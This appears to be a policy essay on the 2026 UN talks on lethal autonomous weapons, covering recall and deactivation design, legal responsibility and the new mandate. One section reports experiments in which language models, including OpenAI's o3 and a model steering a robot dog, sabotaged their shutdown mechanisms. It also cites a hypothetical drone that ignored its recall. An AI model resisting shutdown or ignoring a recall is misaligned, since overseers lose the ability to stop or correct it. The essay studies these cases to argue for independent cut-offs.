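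The limit would have to apply to the whole group. Each munition over the valley could attack only once, so a limit per weapon would have changed nothing. A group-wide pause after the first strike could have saved the other two ambulances. But pauses also have military disadvantages. An air-defence battery facing fifty missiles cannot stop after ten to request approval, and drones waiting for approval over a jammed radio link may never receive a reply.

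### Switching off a weapon that may not comply

States have previously regulated weapons that escape their users' control. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target. The CCW's amended protocol on mines describes several mechanisms for making a mine harmless. One, self-deactivation, irreversibly exhausts a component the mine needs, such as a battery.

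These rules suit a mine because no software controls whether the battery runs down, and they also work without a radio link. The "and/or" in the December draft would similarly have let a state choose a self-destruct timer instead of a recall command. A timer limits how long a weapon can do harm, but it cannot be used to call off an attack if the enemy surrenders ten minutes after launch.

A recall command works only if the signal reaches the weapon and the weapon obeys it. Jamming can block the signal. Engineers can design a weapon to shut down when it loses contact, but then the enemy can disable it with a jammer. The guidance kits that the Pentagon ordered for Ukraine instead continue the attack when jamming cuts the link, so the pilot can no longer call it off.

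The United States proposed requiring deactivation, "to the extent feasible", when a weapon no longer serves the military purpose for which its users activated it. It proposed a separate measure, with the same qualifier, for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement. That measure would have applied well to the recalled drone. The radio worked and headquarters had time to act, so the planner's behaviour was the only obstacle to cancelling the attack. A state might still argue that cancellation is infeasible when a weapon does not respond, which would excuse the failure it is most important to prevent.

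An independent cut-off does not rely on the planner. The drone could carry a second receiver with its own battery, wired to a relay that disarms the warhead or cuts the engine. The planner must be unable to change the relay or block its signal. Testers can then check the cut-off without knowing what the planner has learned, and repeat the check after every software update.

Rockets have long carried systems of this kind, but they do not always work as planned. During the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the rocket began to tumble and its flight termination system fired, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. On a weapon, a cut-off also adds weight, an enemy who steals the code can use it, and a drone can still do damage when it falls with its engine off. Someone must also know when to use the cut-off. The commander in the valley would have needed to see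 the ambulance before the munition reached it.

### Evidence on whether models accept shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether language models comply with being switched off. It gave them a series of simple mathematics problems and told them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The models could edit the program that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged that program in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

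Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, while others almost always complied. Small changes in the wording of the instruction had a large effect on how often models interfered.

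Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were instructed to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. They concluded that the model had been confused about which instruction mattered more and had shown no drive to preserve itself. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model.

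In 2026 Palisade ran the experiment on a patrolling robot dog controlled by a language model. When the model saw a person press the shutdown button, it sometimes altered the software so that the button would not work. It did this in three of ten runs with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated runs.

Confusion seems to explain many of these results, which is good news for developers because they can write clearer instructions. It is less reassuring for an army, because a weapon always has a mission that conflicts with an order to stop. The recalled drone did not need a drive for self-preservation to carry on. Clear wording also does not always work, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued its simulated attack despite a direct prohibition.

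The researchers in these experiments deliberately put the shutdown program where the model could edit it, so the results provide little evidence about a weapon whose cut-off the software cannot reach. They do give a reason to keep the cut-off out of the software's reach. A state that relies on a language model to obey a stop command would need evidence of how that particular model behaves when stopping means failing its task.

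### China's two criteria for unacceptable weapons

China's 2018 position paper to the expert group described LAWS by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention for the whole task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they evolve. China's 2022 paper used the same features, including "evolution" through self-directed learning, to define unacceptable weapons. It described acceptable weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

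If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it covers almost nothing an army would want to build. It would not cover even the recalled drone, which was frozen and attacked only the unit it had orders to attack.

A ban on weapons with any one of these features would be far too broad. It would cover artillery shells, because nobody can terminate them in flight, and many guided missiles, which can't be terminated once they are close to their targets. A ban on weapons that combine autonomy, evolution and the impossibility of termination would be more sensible. It would cover a long-range drone that retrains itself on patrol and cannot receive a recall, but not shells or most existing missiles. It would still miss a drone whose model is frozen before deployment, even though that drone could have learned to misbehave during training.

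Paragraph 36 addresses both ideas, termination through its measures on deactivation and evolution through its measures on self-modification. There is no good evidence that these measures came from China's papers, since many states wanted people to be able to stop these weapons. China had also presented the two ideas as marks of an unacceptable weapon, whereas the elements turn them into measures for controlling a permitted one. The elements therefore do not prohibit a weapon solely because nobody can switch it off, although paragraph 32 might prohibit using it where its effects cannot be anticipated and limited.

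In the final week, China asked to weaken both measures. It objected to the self-modification clause and proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". Its delegate noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, which is a fair reason to be flexible about the method. But the proposed wording would also let a state decide that a weapon needs no means of deactivation.

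## Responsibility when no one erred and nothing broke

Someone must be held responsible when a weapon does harm that no control prevented. The last part of the adopted elements covers responsibility and accountability. These were paragraphs 42 to 46 in the draft of 3 September and are probably about 41 to 45 in the adopted report.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS has the fullest wording on responsibility. It keeps states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible and accountable for their decisions about LAWS, because these duties "cannot be transferred to machines". (SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* quotes an older version that mentions only accountability.) States must also ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command, prevent and suppress violations of international law, and maintain internal mechanisms for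 dealing with incidents. They should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

These paragraphs rule out blaming the munition for what happened to the ambulances in the hypothetical valley. It is less clear who can be blamed, since the commander took the precautions available to her and the munition worked as it had in its tests.

### The argument that only error and malfunction count

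These paragraphs are the best support for the contrary reading. IHL binds people and states, not machines, so a breach must be something a person or state did or neglected to do, not something a munition did. An investigator therefore starts from the burning ambulances and looks for a wrong human decision. If there is one, the cause is human error. If every decision was sound, the investigator looks for a malfunction. In the valley there was neither, so the investigator finds nobody to hold responsible.

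The recommended measures fit this view, since interfaces, guidance and training mainly help against operator error. The December draft recommends them partly to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements", which makes sense if most such attacks happen because people misunderstand their weapons. The recommended training covers a weapon's limitations, but instructors can teach only those that someone has found, so the commander would not have learned about the masts from another week of training.

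The December draft requires investigation only of incidents that "may involve violations of IHL". An army that decides early that nobody broke the law could stop before anyone has looked at the training pictures. This duty became weaker in the final week. Russia called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. The next day the United Nations recorded the chair, Robert in den Bosch, saying he had cut it to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

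That cut also removed the words about investigation and reporting. Britain's delegate noticed that the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms should do about incidents. The United States wanted to change "must" to "need to", because it did not believe the paragraph reflected a current legal obligation. Pakistan and Ukraine had argued the day before that customary law already requires states to investigate.

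The argument describes the remedies in these paragraphs well, but it fits other parts of the text badly. The drafts also asked states to prevent unintended bias, including bias in data sets. A recogniser that learned from unrepresentative pictures to look for masts has something very like a data-set bias, which is neither an operator's mistake nor a broken part. Paragraph 32 concerns a weapon's effects, regardless of their cause.

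"Decisions" may also cover more than the argument assumes. The December draft applies the principle of human responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle, so the decisions include choosing the training pictures and buying the munition. Pakistan's delegate read the passage as making states responsible for the consequences of their decisions as well as for the decisions themselves. On that reading, a state could have to answer for the ambulances even if every decision was reasonable. Turkey's statement of 4 September is an obstacle to this reading because, according to the United Nations, it listed paragraphs 41 and 42 among those that reflect only existing obligations.

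Delegations did not agree on what "accountable" means. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the American delegate said there had been a debate over whether the word is a synonym for "responsible" or refers to holding people to account for violating a rule. Under the narrower meaning, no one could be held accountable for an accident in which no rule was violated.

### Unintended engagements and loss of control

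An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The attack on the ambulances was one, whatever its cause. The December draft uses the term without defining it, but the Pentagon has defined it since 2012 in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 revision bases the definition on what commanders and operators intended, and also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

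The directive's definition of failure is similarly broad. It covers a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", and the possible causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The munition performed as designed but not as intended, so the attack on the ambulances was a failure under this definition. A convoy of ambulances with tall masts is also a fair example of an unanticipated situation. The American military's rules therefore go beyond operator error and malfunction, although the United States resisted several UN paragraphs that might have done the same.

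In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The articles also treated unintended engagements as a risk for states to reduce, but their title referred to measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law", which is a different starting point from the directive's. An army can demand that its weapons work and treat any departure from its intentions as a failure, but under a text based on that law, a failure matters mainly if it contributes to an unlawful attack.

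Russia wanted paragraph 32 to include paragraph 23(a) of the 2019 report. The 2019 paragraph lists loss of control as a risk for states to consider, along with unintended engagements, proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups. It does not limit loss of control to cases in which an operator made a mistake or a part broke.

It is unclear what the 2019 delegates meant by "loss of control of the system". The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2019 list has the same two risks in the same order but omits "to unauthorized parties". If the delegates had the American phrase in mind, they were probably thinking of hackers or thieves taking control of a weapon.

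Without those three words, though, the phrase also fits a weapon that has not been stolen but that nobody can stop. That reading is compatible with the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unintended outcomes. The invented drone that kept flying after its recall would meet that definition.

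The phrase had little influence on later texts. The eleven guiding principles that the group adopted in 2019 mention proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups, and the December 2025 draft mentions unintended engagements, but neither mentions loss of control. Russia said that over several sessions it had proposed restoring the 2019 passage and had heard no particular objections.

South Korea preferred that the passage replace the closing paragraph, then numbered 47, which was about taking the elements into account in design, development and use. Russia considered that paragraph redundant, but Brazil objected that design is the most critical phase, and Mexico said it could not support removing it.

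Neither proposal seems to have succeeded. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text removed references to design and development, and the 2019 passage opens with those words. Turkey's statement also placed the report's recommendations in paragraph 46, which leaves little room for a closing paragraph before them. The adopted elements therefore very probably omit loss of control. States can still cite the 2019 report, but a recommendation to consider a risk "as appropriate" does not establish who is responsible for any resulting harm.

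### Whether anyone committed a crime

Deliberately attacking ambulances is a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must prove that the accused intentionally directed the attack at protected medical vehicles. The commander in the valley directed her attack at radars. The statute also treats people as intending a result if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events, but she expected no civilians and had test results showing that the munition could recognise a radar.

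Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is easier to prove. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessly attacking civilians can be a crime, although negligence is not enough. ICC judges have tended to read their statute more strictly. Marta Bo argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) that mental states involving risk-taking suit these weapons better than direct intent. But even recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and nobody knew about the masts. An officer who launched the same munition a week later, after reading about the ambulances, would be much easier to convict.

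Command responsibility makes superiors guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A military commander can be guilty without knowing about the crimes, if she should have known. Even under this lower standard, the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one.

The developers would be no easier to convict. They worked years before the attack, perhaps in peacetime, and wanted the recogniser to find radars. According to the United Nations, Ukraine suggested that the paragraph on individual accountability could also cover the development and acquisition of weapons, but thought this unnecessary because the paragraph on legal reviews already dealt with those stages.

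Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow concluded in *Killer Robots* (2007) that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly be blamed for a fully autonomous weapon's crimes. He therefore thought it would be unethical to use such weapons.

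Armies are used to harmful attacks that lead to no criminal charge. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing at least 42 people. The US military's inquiry blamed human errors, flawed procedures and equipment failures. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because the people involved had not known they were striking a hospital. Sixteen of them received administrative punishments. An inquiry into the valley attack would have nobody to discipline, even administratively, unless it broadened its definition of a mistake.

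A state that has to produce an accountable individual after every incident could easily punish a commander for choices she could not influence, since whoever ordered the launch is the obvious candidate. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people absorb the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to delegates, makes accountability depend on meaningful human control. On that view, punishing the commander would satisfy the paragraph on individual accountability without making anyone meaningfully accountable.

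Turkey told the group that how to attribute guilt to individuals is unsettled. In den Bosch replied that traceability, predictability and reliability had been added to the text for that reason. Pakistan and other participants made the same connection. Britain was more cautious, saying that "traceable" generally does not refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Colijn and Podar (2025), in a report for the youth organisation Encode Justice, identify unpredictability, a lack of transparency and unreliability as the main technical risks of these weapons, and accountability as one of the principles at stake.

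The adopted elements contain none of the chair's three words, so Turkey's question has no answer in the text. Including those words probably would not have provided one. Good records would have led the investigators to the masts and helped prove the commander innocent, but traceability cannot identify a guilty person when there is none.

### What the state may still owe

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. According to Digital Watch, the expert group's 2022 report affirmed that every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons entails the responsibility of the state. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, defined an internationally wrongful act in 2001 as one that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations.

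Attribution is simple in the valley case because soldiers launched the munition, and Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The learned recogniser does not change this, any more than an ordinary missile's guidance system would.

Establishing a breach is harder. The Commission's test does not itself require intent or negligence, but the rule in question may. The ban on attacking civilians covers attacks directed at them, which suggests that the attacker's purpose matters. Lawyers for the victims could instead invoke the duty to respect and protect medical vehicles, which depends less obviously on purpose. The state would answer that an honest and reasonable mistake breaches neither rule, and lawyers disagree about whether that is correct.

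A German case shows how hard it can be to win such a claim. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, and it killed dozens of civilians. Their relatives sued Germany for compensation, but in 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim, partly because German state-liability law did not cover military operations abroad. The court also found that the colonel had not breached his duties, because he could not have recognised from the information he had that civilians were there. The commander in the valley would have a similar defence. International courts would apply different law, but civilians usually cannot bring cases to them.

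The state's position would be weaker in the case of the drone that ignored its recall. The officers at headquarters committed no crime, because they tried to stop the attack. But the state could not claim to have mistaken the enemy unit for a lawful target, because it knew the unit had surrendered before its drone attacked.

The state might plead force majeure, a defence for unforeseen events beyond a state's control that make it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. Under the Commission's articles, the defence is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state had assumed the risk. A state whose army chose a learned planner and sent its recall orders through it would therefore struggle to use the defence. This is probably the clearest case in which the state is responsible even though no individual is guilty.

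### Whether the launch was the breach

Supporters of a broad reading can argue that the breach in the valley occurred at launch. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapons, so an army that launches a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict has arguably breached that duty. On this reading, the people who chose the munition failed in their duty, even though the munition has no duties of its own and no part of it broke.

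This reply accepts the contrary reading's main premise, that every breach consists of human conduct, but holds that this doesn't limit the text much because somebody always decides to launch. The argument also relies on existing law, so states can accept it without agreeing to anything new. Ukraine applied similar reasoning to biased systems, telling the group that the law already requires reducing bias as a precaution and that the relevant paragraphs should use "must".

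The reply is weaker for unknown risks. The CCW's amended protocol on mines describes feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time. Nobody could have taken a precaution against masts in particular without suspecting that they might cause a failure. But researchers had documented for years that recognisers sometimes fail on vehicles unlike those in their tests, so the army could have known about the problem and taken a general precaution against it.

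For example, an observation drone could have filmed traffic in the region before the attack, and the army could have run the footage through the recogniser while a person checked the labels. If 2 per cent of the vehicles had masts, a random sample of 100 would include at least one about 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 400 would almost certainly include one. The checker would then have seen the recogniser label an ordinary lorry as a radar.

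If the army had time for this check and skipped it, there is a good case that it breached an existing duty. If the radars were about to guide missiles at aircraft already in the air, there was no time to film the roads that day. But the army might have filmed them months earlier, and the duty applies to planners as well as the commander on the spot. How much it had to do would depend on what it knew about where it was likely to fight.

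This reasoning establishes a breach only where somebody failed to take a feasible precaution, so it cannot cover learned misbehaviour in the strict sense, which occurs despite reasonable care. To cover that too, states would have to treat any use near civilians of a weapon with learned behaviour as unreasonable in itself.

### When control fails but nothing is attacked

Suppose the drone does not respond to its recall, but its target has already driven away. The drone circles over empty fields until it runs out of fuel and crashes without hurting anyone. Headquarters has lost control of it just as completely as in the version with an attack, but there is no unlawful attack to attribute to the state. IHL also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, so a lawyer could argue that the army breached that duty by using the drone at all. This argument would be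 hard to win with no civilians nearby.

The accountability measures are unlikely to help here. Under the December wording, states must have mechanisms for incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and a crash in an empty field probably doesn't involve one. An engineer would still want to know about the crash, because the same fault could kill people on the next flight. The Pentagon's directive fits this case better because it aims to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, whether or not one has happened.

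Civil aviation has a system for learning from such incidents. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from American pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish the people who file them, unless they concern accidents or crimes. An army could collect similar reports of ignored recalls and misidentified vehicles. It would have to keep them separate from its search for an accountable individual, because officers who expect blame for a near miss have a reason not to report it.

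### Compensation without fault

Robert in den Bosch told Reuters (2026) in March that some participants want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps in IHL. Mozambique's delegate said in September that more autonomy should not create such a gap. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2022) that the gap is much older than autonomous weapons. Prosecutors can charge individuals with war crimes, and states owe reparations for unlawful acts, but nobody owes anything to civilians whom an army harms by accident in a lawful attack.

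Crootof proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful. The victims in the valley would need to show only that the army's attack had injured them, not that the commander was reckless or the recogniser defective. The army would then have a financial reason to look for faults like the one involving the masts, even where the law did not require it to.

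A 1972 convention provides a precedent for liability without fault between states. It makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed compensation, partly under the convention, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay three million Canadian dollars.

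States have preferred to pay voluntarily for harm done in war. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal liability. Such payments can help families, but a government can decide not to make them, and it need not explain what went wrong.

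States would probably resist a duty to pay for lawful attacks, and someone would have to decide disputed claims in the middle of a war. If autonomous weapons harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives, a scheme limited to them could also increase civilian harm, because armies could avoid paying by going back to artillery. Crootof's proposal avoids this problem by covering all weapons, though that makes it more expensive and even harder to negotiate. The December draft has no provision on compensation.

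## What legal force the text has and what the forum can do

A new legal duty, such as a duty to compensate victims, would have to come from a treaty or customary law, and the adopted elements are neither. They are part of a report by an expert group that cannot make law, so adopting them did not change any state's legal obligations. Where paragraphs such as 31 and 32 use "must", the duty exists only if Additional Protocol I, another treaty or customary law already imposes it.

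The group also left open what kind of instrument the elements are for. The opening clause of the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS repeats the mandate's wording about not prejudging an instrument's nature, so nobody can cite the elements as a promise of a treaty or as proof that states agreed to do without one. Turkey put on record its understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. That understanding does not bind other states, but it accurately describes a report of this kind.

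A non-binding text can still influence how lawyers interpret binding ones. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. A lawyer for the ambulance crews in the invented valley could argue that paragraph 32 records such an agreement about indiscriminate weapons. But the ban on indiscriminate attacks is in Additional Protocol I, which has different parties from the CCW. The International Law Commission also noted in 2018 that adoption by consensus does not necessarily mean agreement on substance, and Turkey's statement suggests there was none here.

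Governments can also give such a text force through contracts. The Montreux Document of 2008, on private military and security companies, has no legal force of its own. It restates existing law in one part and lists good practices in another, much as the elements mix "must" and "should". Security companies later signed a related code of conduct, an association now monitors them, and the US State Department has made membership in that association a condition of some contracts. An army buying a target recogniser could write the elements into its contract with the supplier, though it is not required to.

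### What the main states wanted next

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news article based largely on the conference documents, summarises the paper. The United States also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It wanted a first version of the text by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

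The point about revision is a good one for machine-learning systems, because a treaty that specified tests for the recognition systems of 2026 could be out of date before it entered into force. But states can put general duties in a treaty and technical details in an annex that is easier to change. A five-year timetable also weakens the claim that the non-binding route has the advantage of speed.

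Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections at the Review Conference and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia also cited its 2024 working paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Their account is one-sided, since Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in the Guardian's report.

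Austria, with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to finish a draft protocol by that year's meeting of the parties. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements instead of experts discussing them again.

The Guardian listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Three weeks earlier, China had abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The two positions are compatible if China would accept a narrow protocol. A ban limited to weapons with all five features on China's own list would restrict it very little.

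Britain's position is less clear. The Guardian counted it among the states that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, along with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. But in the same report, it described European and NATO states as supportive of a protocol or willing to consider one. Perhaps some governments would accept a protocol eventually but did not want to commit to one in November.

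### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and finished just before 5 a.m. on the 21st. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They failed to agree on the introductory part of a final declaration and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several states that are not parties.

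The conference agreed on a new mandate for the expert group. 日本時事新聞 sets out the proposals before the conference side by side, so the mandate can be compared with them.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | non-binding text | first version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
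| Proposal in a conference document | new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | instrument of undecided nature | report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the adopted mandate, which does not use the word "negotiate", the group is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The parties have again declined to prejudge its nature. The instrument should specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS, and how states should implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal nature and form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

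This is some progress, because the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The group will have 20 days over two years, whereas the seven states wanted more than that in 2027 alone. Its first session starts on 1 March 2027.

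The mandate's words about developing the law matter most for learned misbehaviour. An instrument that only explains existing IHL would leave the commander in the valley with the same good defence. A duty to fit a cut-off that the planner cannot override, or to test for conditions missing from the training data, would probably need new law. The mandate lets the group discuss whether to make such law, but any state can block a recommendation to do so.

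The conference also formally endorsed the elements. They are now the starting point for the next text, and the treaty's parties back them as well as the parties' experts. Endorsement does not make them binding.

日本時事新聞 reports that the endorsed text excludes an attack from the characterisation of LAWS only if personnel determine both its timing and its specific target. The drone discussed earlier that ignored its recall would probably count as LAWS after all, because its planner chose the moment of attack. The article also reports that, under the text, people should be able to stop or deactivate the weapons as far as feasible, which is close to the qualifier the United States had proposed.

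### How many states wanted a binding instrument

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. If all of them are parties to the CCW, that is about three quarters of the membership. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states were pushing for a new law. Neither figure comes from a vote.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee adopted a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, with 163 states in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Assembly was less direct the year before, when it asked the parties in resolution 80/57 to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A state can support negotiations and still prefer a non-binding result, so the vote does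 not show that 163 states favour a binding treaty.

The CCW gives the majority a little more power than its recent meetings suggest. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least 18, can require the UN to convene a conference on an additional protocol. But the conference must adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention in 1980, by consensus, so the majority could get a conference and still not get a protocol.

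An adopted protocol would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, and Russia and the United States could stay out. When they block a mandate, they therefore prevent other states from using the CCW to bind themselves, as well as protecting their own freedom. This matters to them because a protocol can shape expectations and arms sales even for states outside it.

### What the existing protocols provide

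The existing protocols are the best guide to what a sixth could add, because the major powers have already accepted most of the arrangements they contain for other weapons.

| Text | Information for other states | Rules before use | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV, blinding lasers (1995) | none of its own | ban on transfer | none |
| Amended Protocol II, mines (1996) | annual reports and conferences | technical limits on failure, ban on transferring prohibited mines | none |
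| Protocol V, explosive remnants (2003) | records of munitions used, annual conferences | voluntary standards for manufacture and testing | none |
| Adopted elements (2026) | voluntary exchange of review practices in the drafts | legal review of new weapons | none |

Amended Protocol II has the most developed institutions. Its parties report each year on matters such as training, legislation and how they meet the technical requirements. According to a United Nations conference document, a group of experts reviews how the protocol is working, including matters arising from these reports. The protocol requires states to prevent violations by people under their jurisdiction and to impose criminal penalties for the most serious violations. A protocol on LAWS with the same structure could ask each state to report how it tests its weapons after retraining and how it stops one that fails to carry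 out an order.

Protocol V is less well known but in one respect more relevant. It deals with shells and bombs that fail to explode and then kill people after the fighting, which can happen without any soldier doing anything wrong. A voluntary annex recommends that states monitor production quality, test munitions under varied conditions and require high reliability when they buy or sell them. The CCW therefore has a precedent for addressing harm without operator error and for advising manufacturers through their governments. The precedent is limited, however, because the annex is only advice and a dud shell is an ordinary malfunction that engineers know how to measure.

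In 2006 the parties also adopted a compliance procedure for the convention and all its protocols. The parties report on their compliance every year, can raise concerns with each other, and can ask a pool of experts for help. UNODA lists an analysis of these reports among the papers for the parties' 2025 meeting. States write the reports themselves, and no official can visit an army to check that they are accurate.

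### What the CCW lacks for managing a loss of control

The lack of inspections would be the hardest gap to fill. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to military sites and private chemical plants to take samples and compare them with what the state has declared. An inspector could similarly check an autonomous drone's fuel tank, warhead and cut-off circuit. But inspecting a large neural network does not reliably reveal what it will do, and the owner could replace the drone's software soon after the inspector left.

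This is a reason to write rules that an inspector could check. An inspector could fairly easily verify the rule "the recall signal must reach an engine relay that the planner cannot alter", but would find it almost impossible to verify "the planner must obey recall orders". States may still refuse access to their newest weapons for fear of revealing how to defeat them. Turkey had already ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

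Incident reporting between states would be more achievable. The elements deal with incidents inside each state. If two armies bought the same recognition system and one of them attacked ambulances with it, nothing in the text would require anyone to warn the other army.

Rival powers have accepted such duties before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of accidental or unauthorised incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war. The agreement also covers "any other unexplained incident". That wording suits learned misbehaviour well because a government would not have to decide whether a person or a machine was at fault before notifying the other side.

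The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 led within five months to a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Under it, states must report accidents at civilian reactors if the radiation could cross a border, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. States would probably want the same exception for autonomous weapons. Even a voluntary system could help when several armies have bought the same faulty component, since none of them gains from leaving the fault in place.

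The CCW also has no permanent technical body. Its expert group consists mainly of diplomats, lawyers and officers, who meet for two weeks a year with invited specialists. The new mandate adds one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention, but the new staff member will help organise meetings, not evaluate planners. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member independent scientific panel on AI. The panel could in principle have advised the group, but states limited it to the non-military domain.

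Reach over developers is limited for a different reason. Treaties bind states, which must then bind companies through national laws or contracts. This can work well, as it has in the chemical industry, but it requires states to agree on what companies must do, and the elements contain little on that.

General-purpose models add another difficulty because their developers may not make weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. If an army builds a targeting system on such a model, civilian rules may cover the model while military rules cover the weapon, leaving no one responsible for telling the weapon's testers what the developer knows.

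### The case for using this forum

The best argument for the CCW is still that its members include the states with the most capable weapons, where a loss of control matters most. In a joint appeal before the Review Conference, the UN and the ICRC called the CCW the "clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding instrument.

The alternative is a separate treaty among willing states. In February 2007, after the CCW had failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, Norway brought together states that wanted a ban. They adopted a treaty 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in that process, told the Guardian that states could agree on an autonomous weapons treaty just as quickly. She is probably right about the speed, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

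Whether a state joins a treaty matters more for some risks than for others. A ban on cluster munitions protects civilians wherever its members fight, even if other states keep the weapons. If the danger is that one army launches thousands of drones that nobody can recall, a treaty that the army's government hasn't joined does much less. It could still influence that army indirectly, by shaping what suppliers build and what allies agree to operate together.

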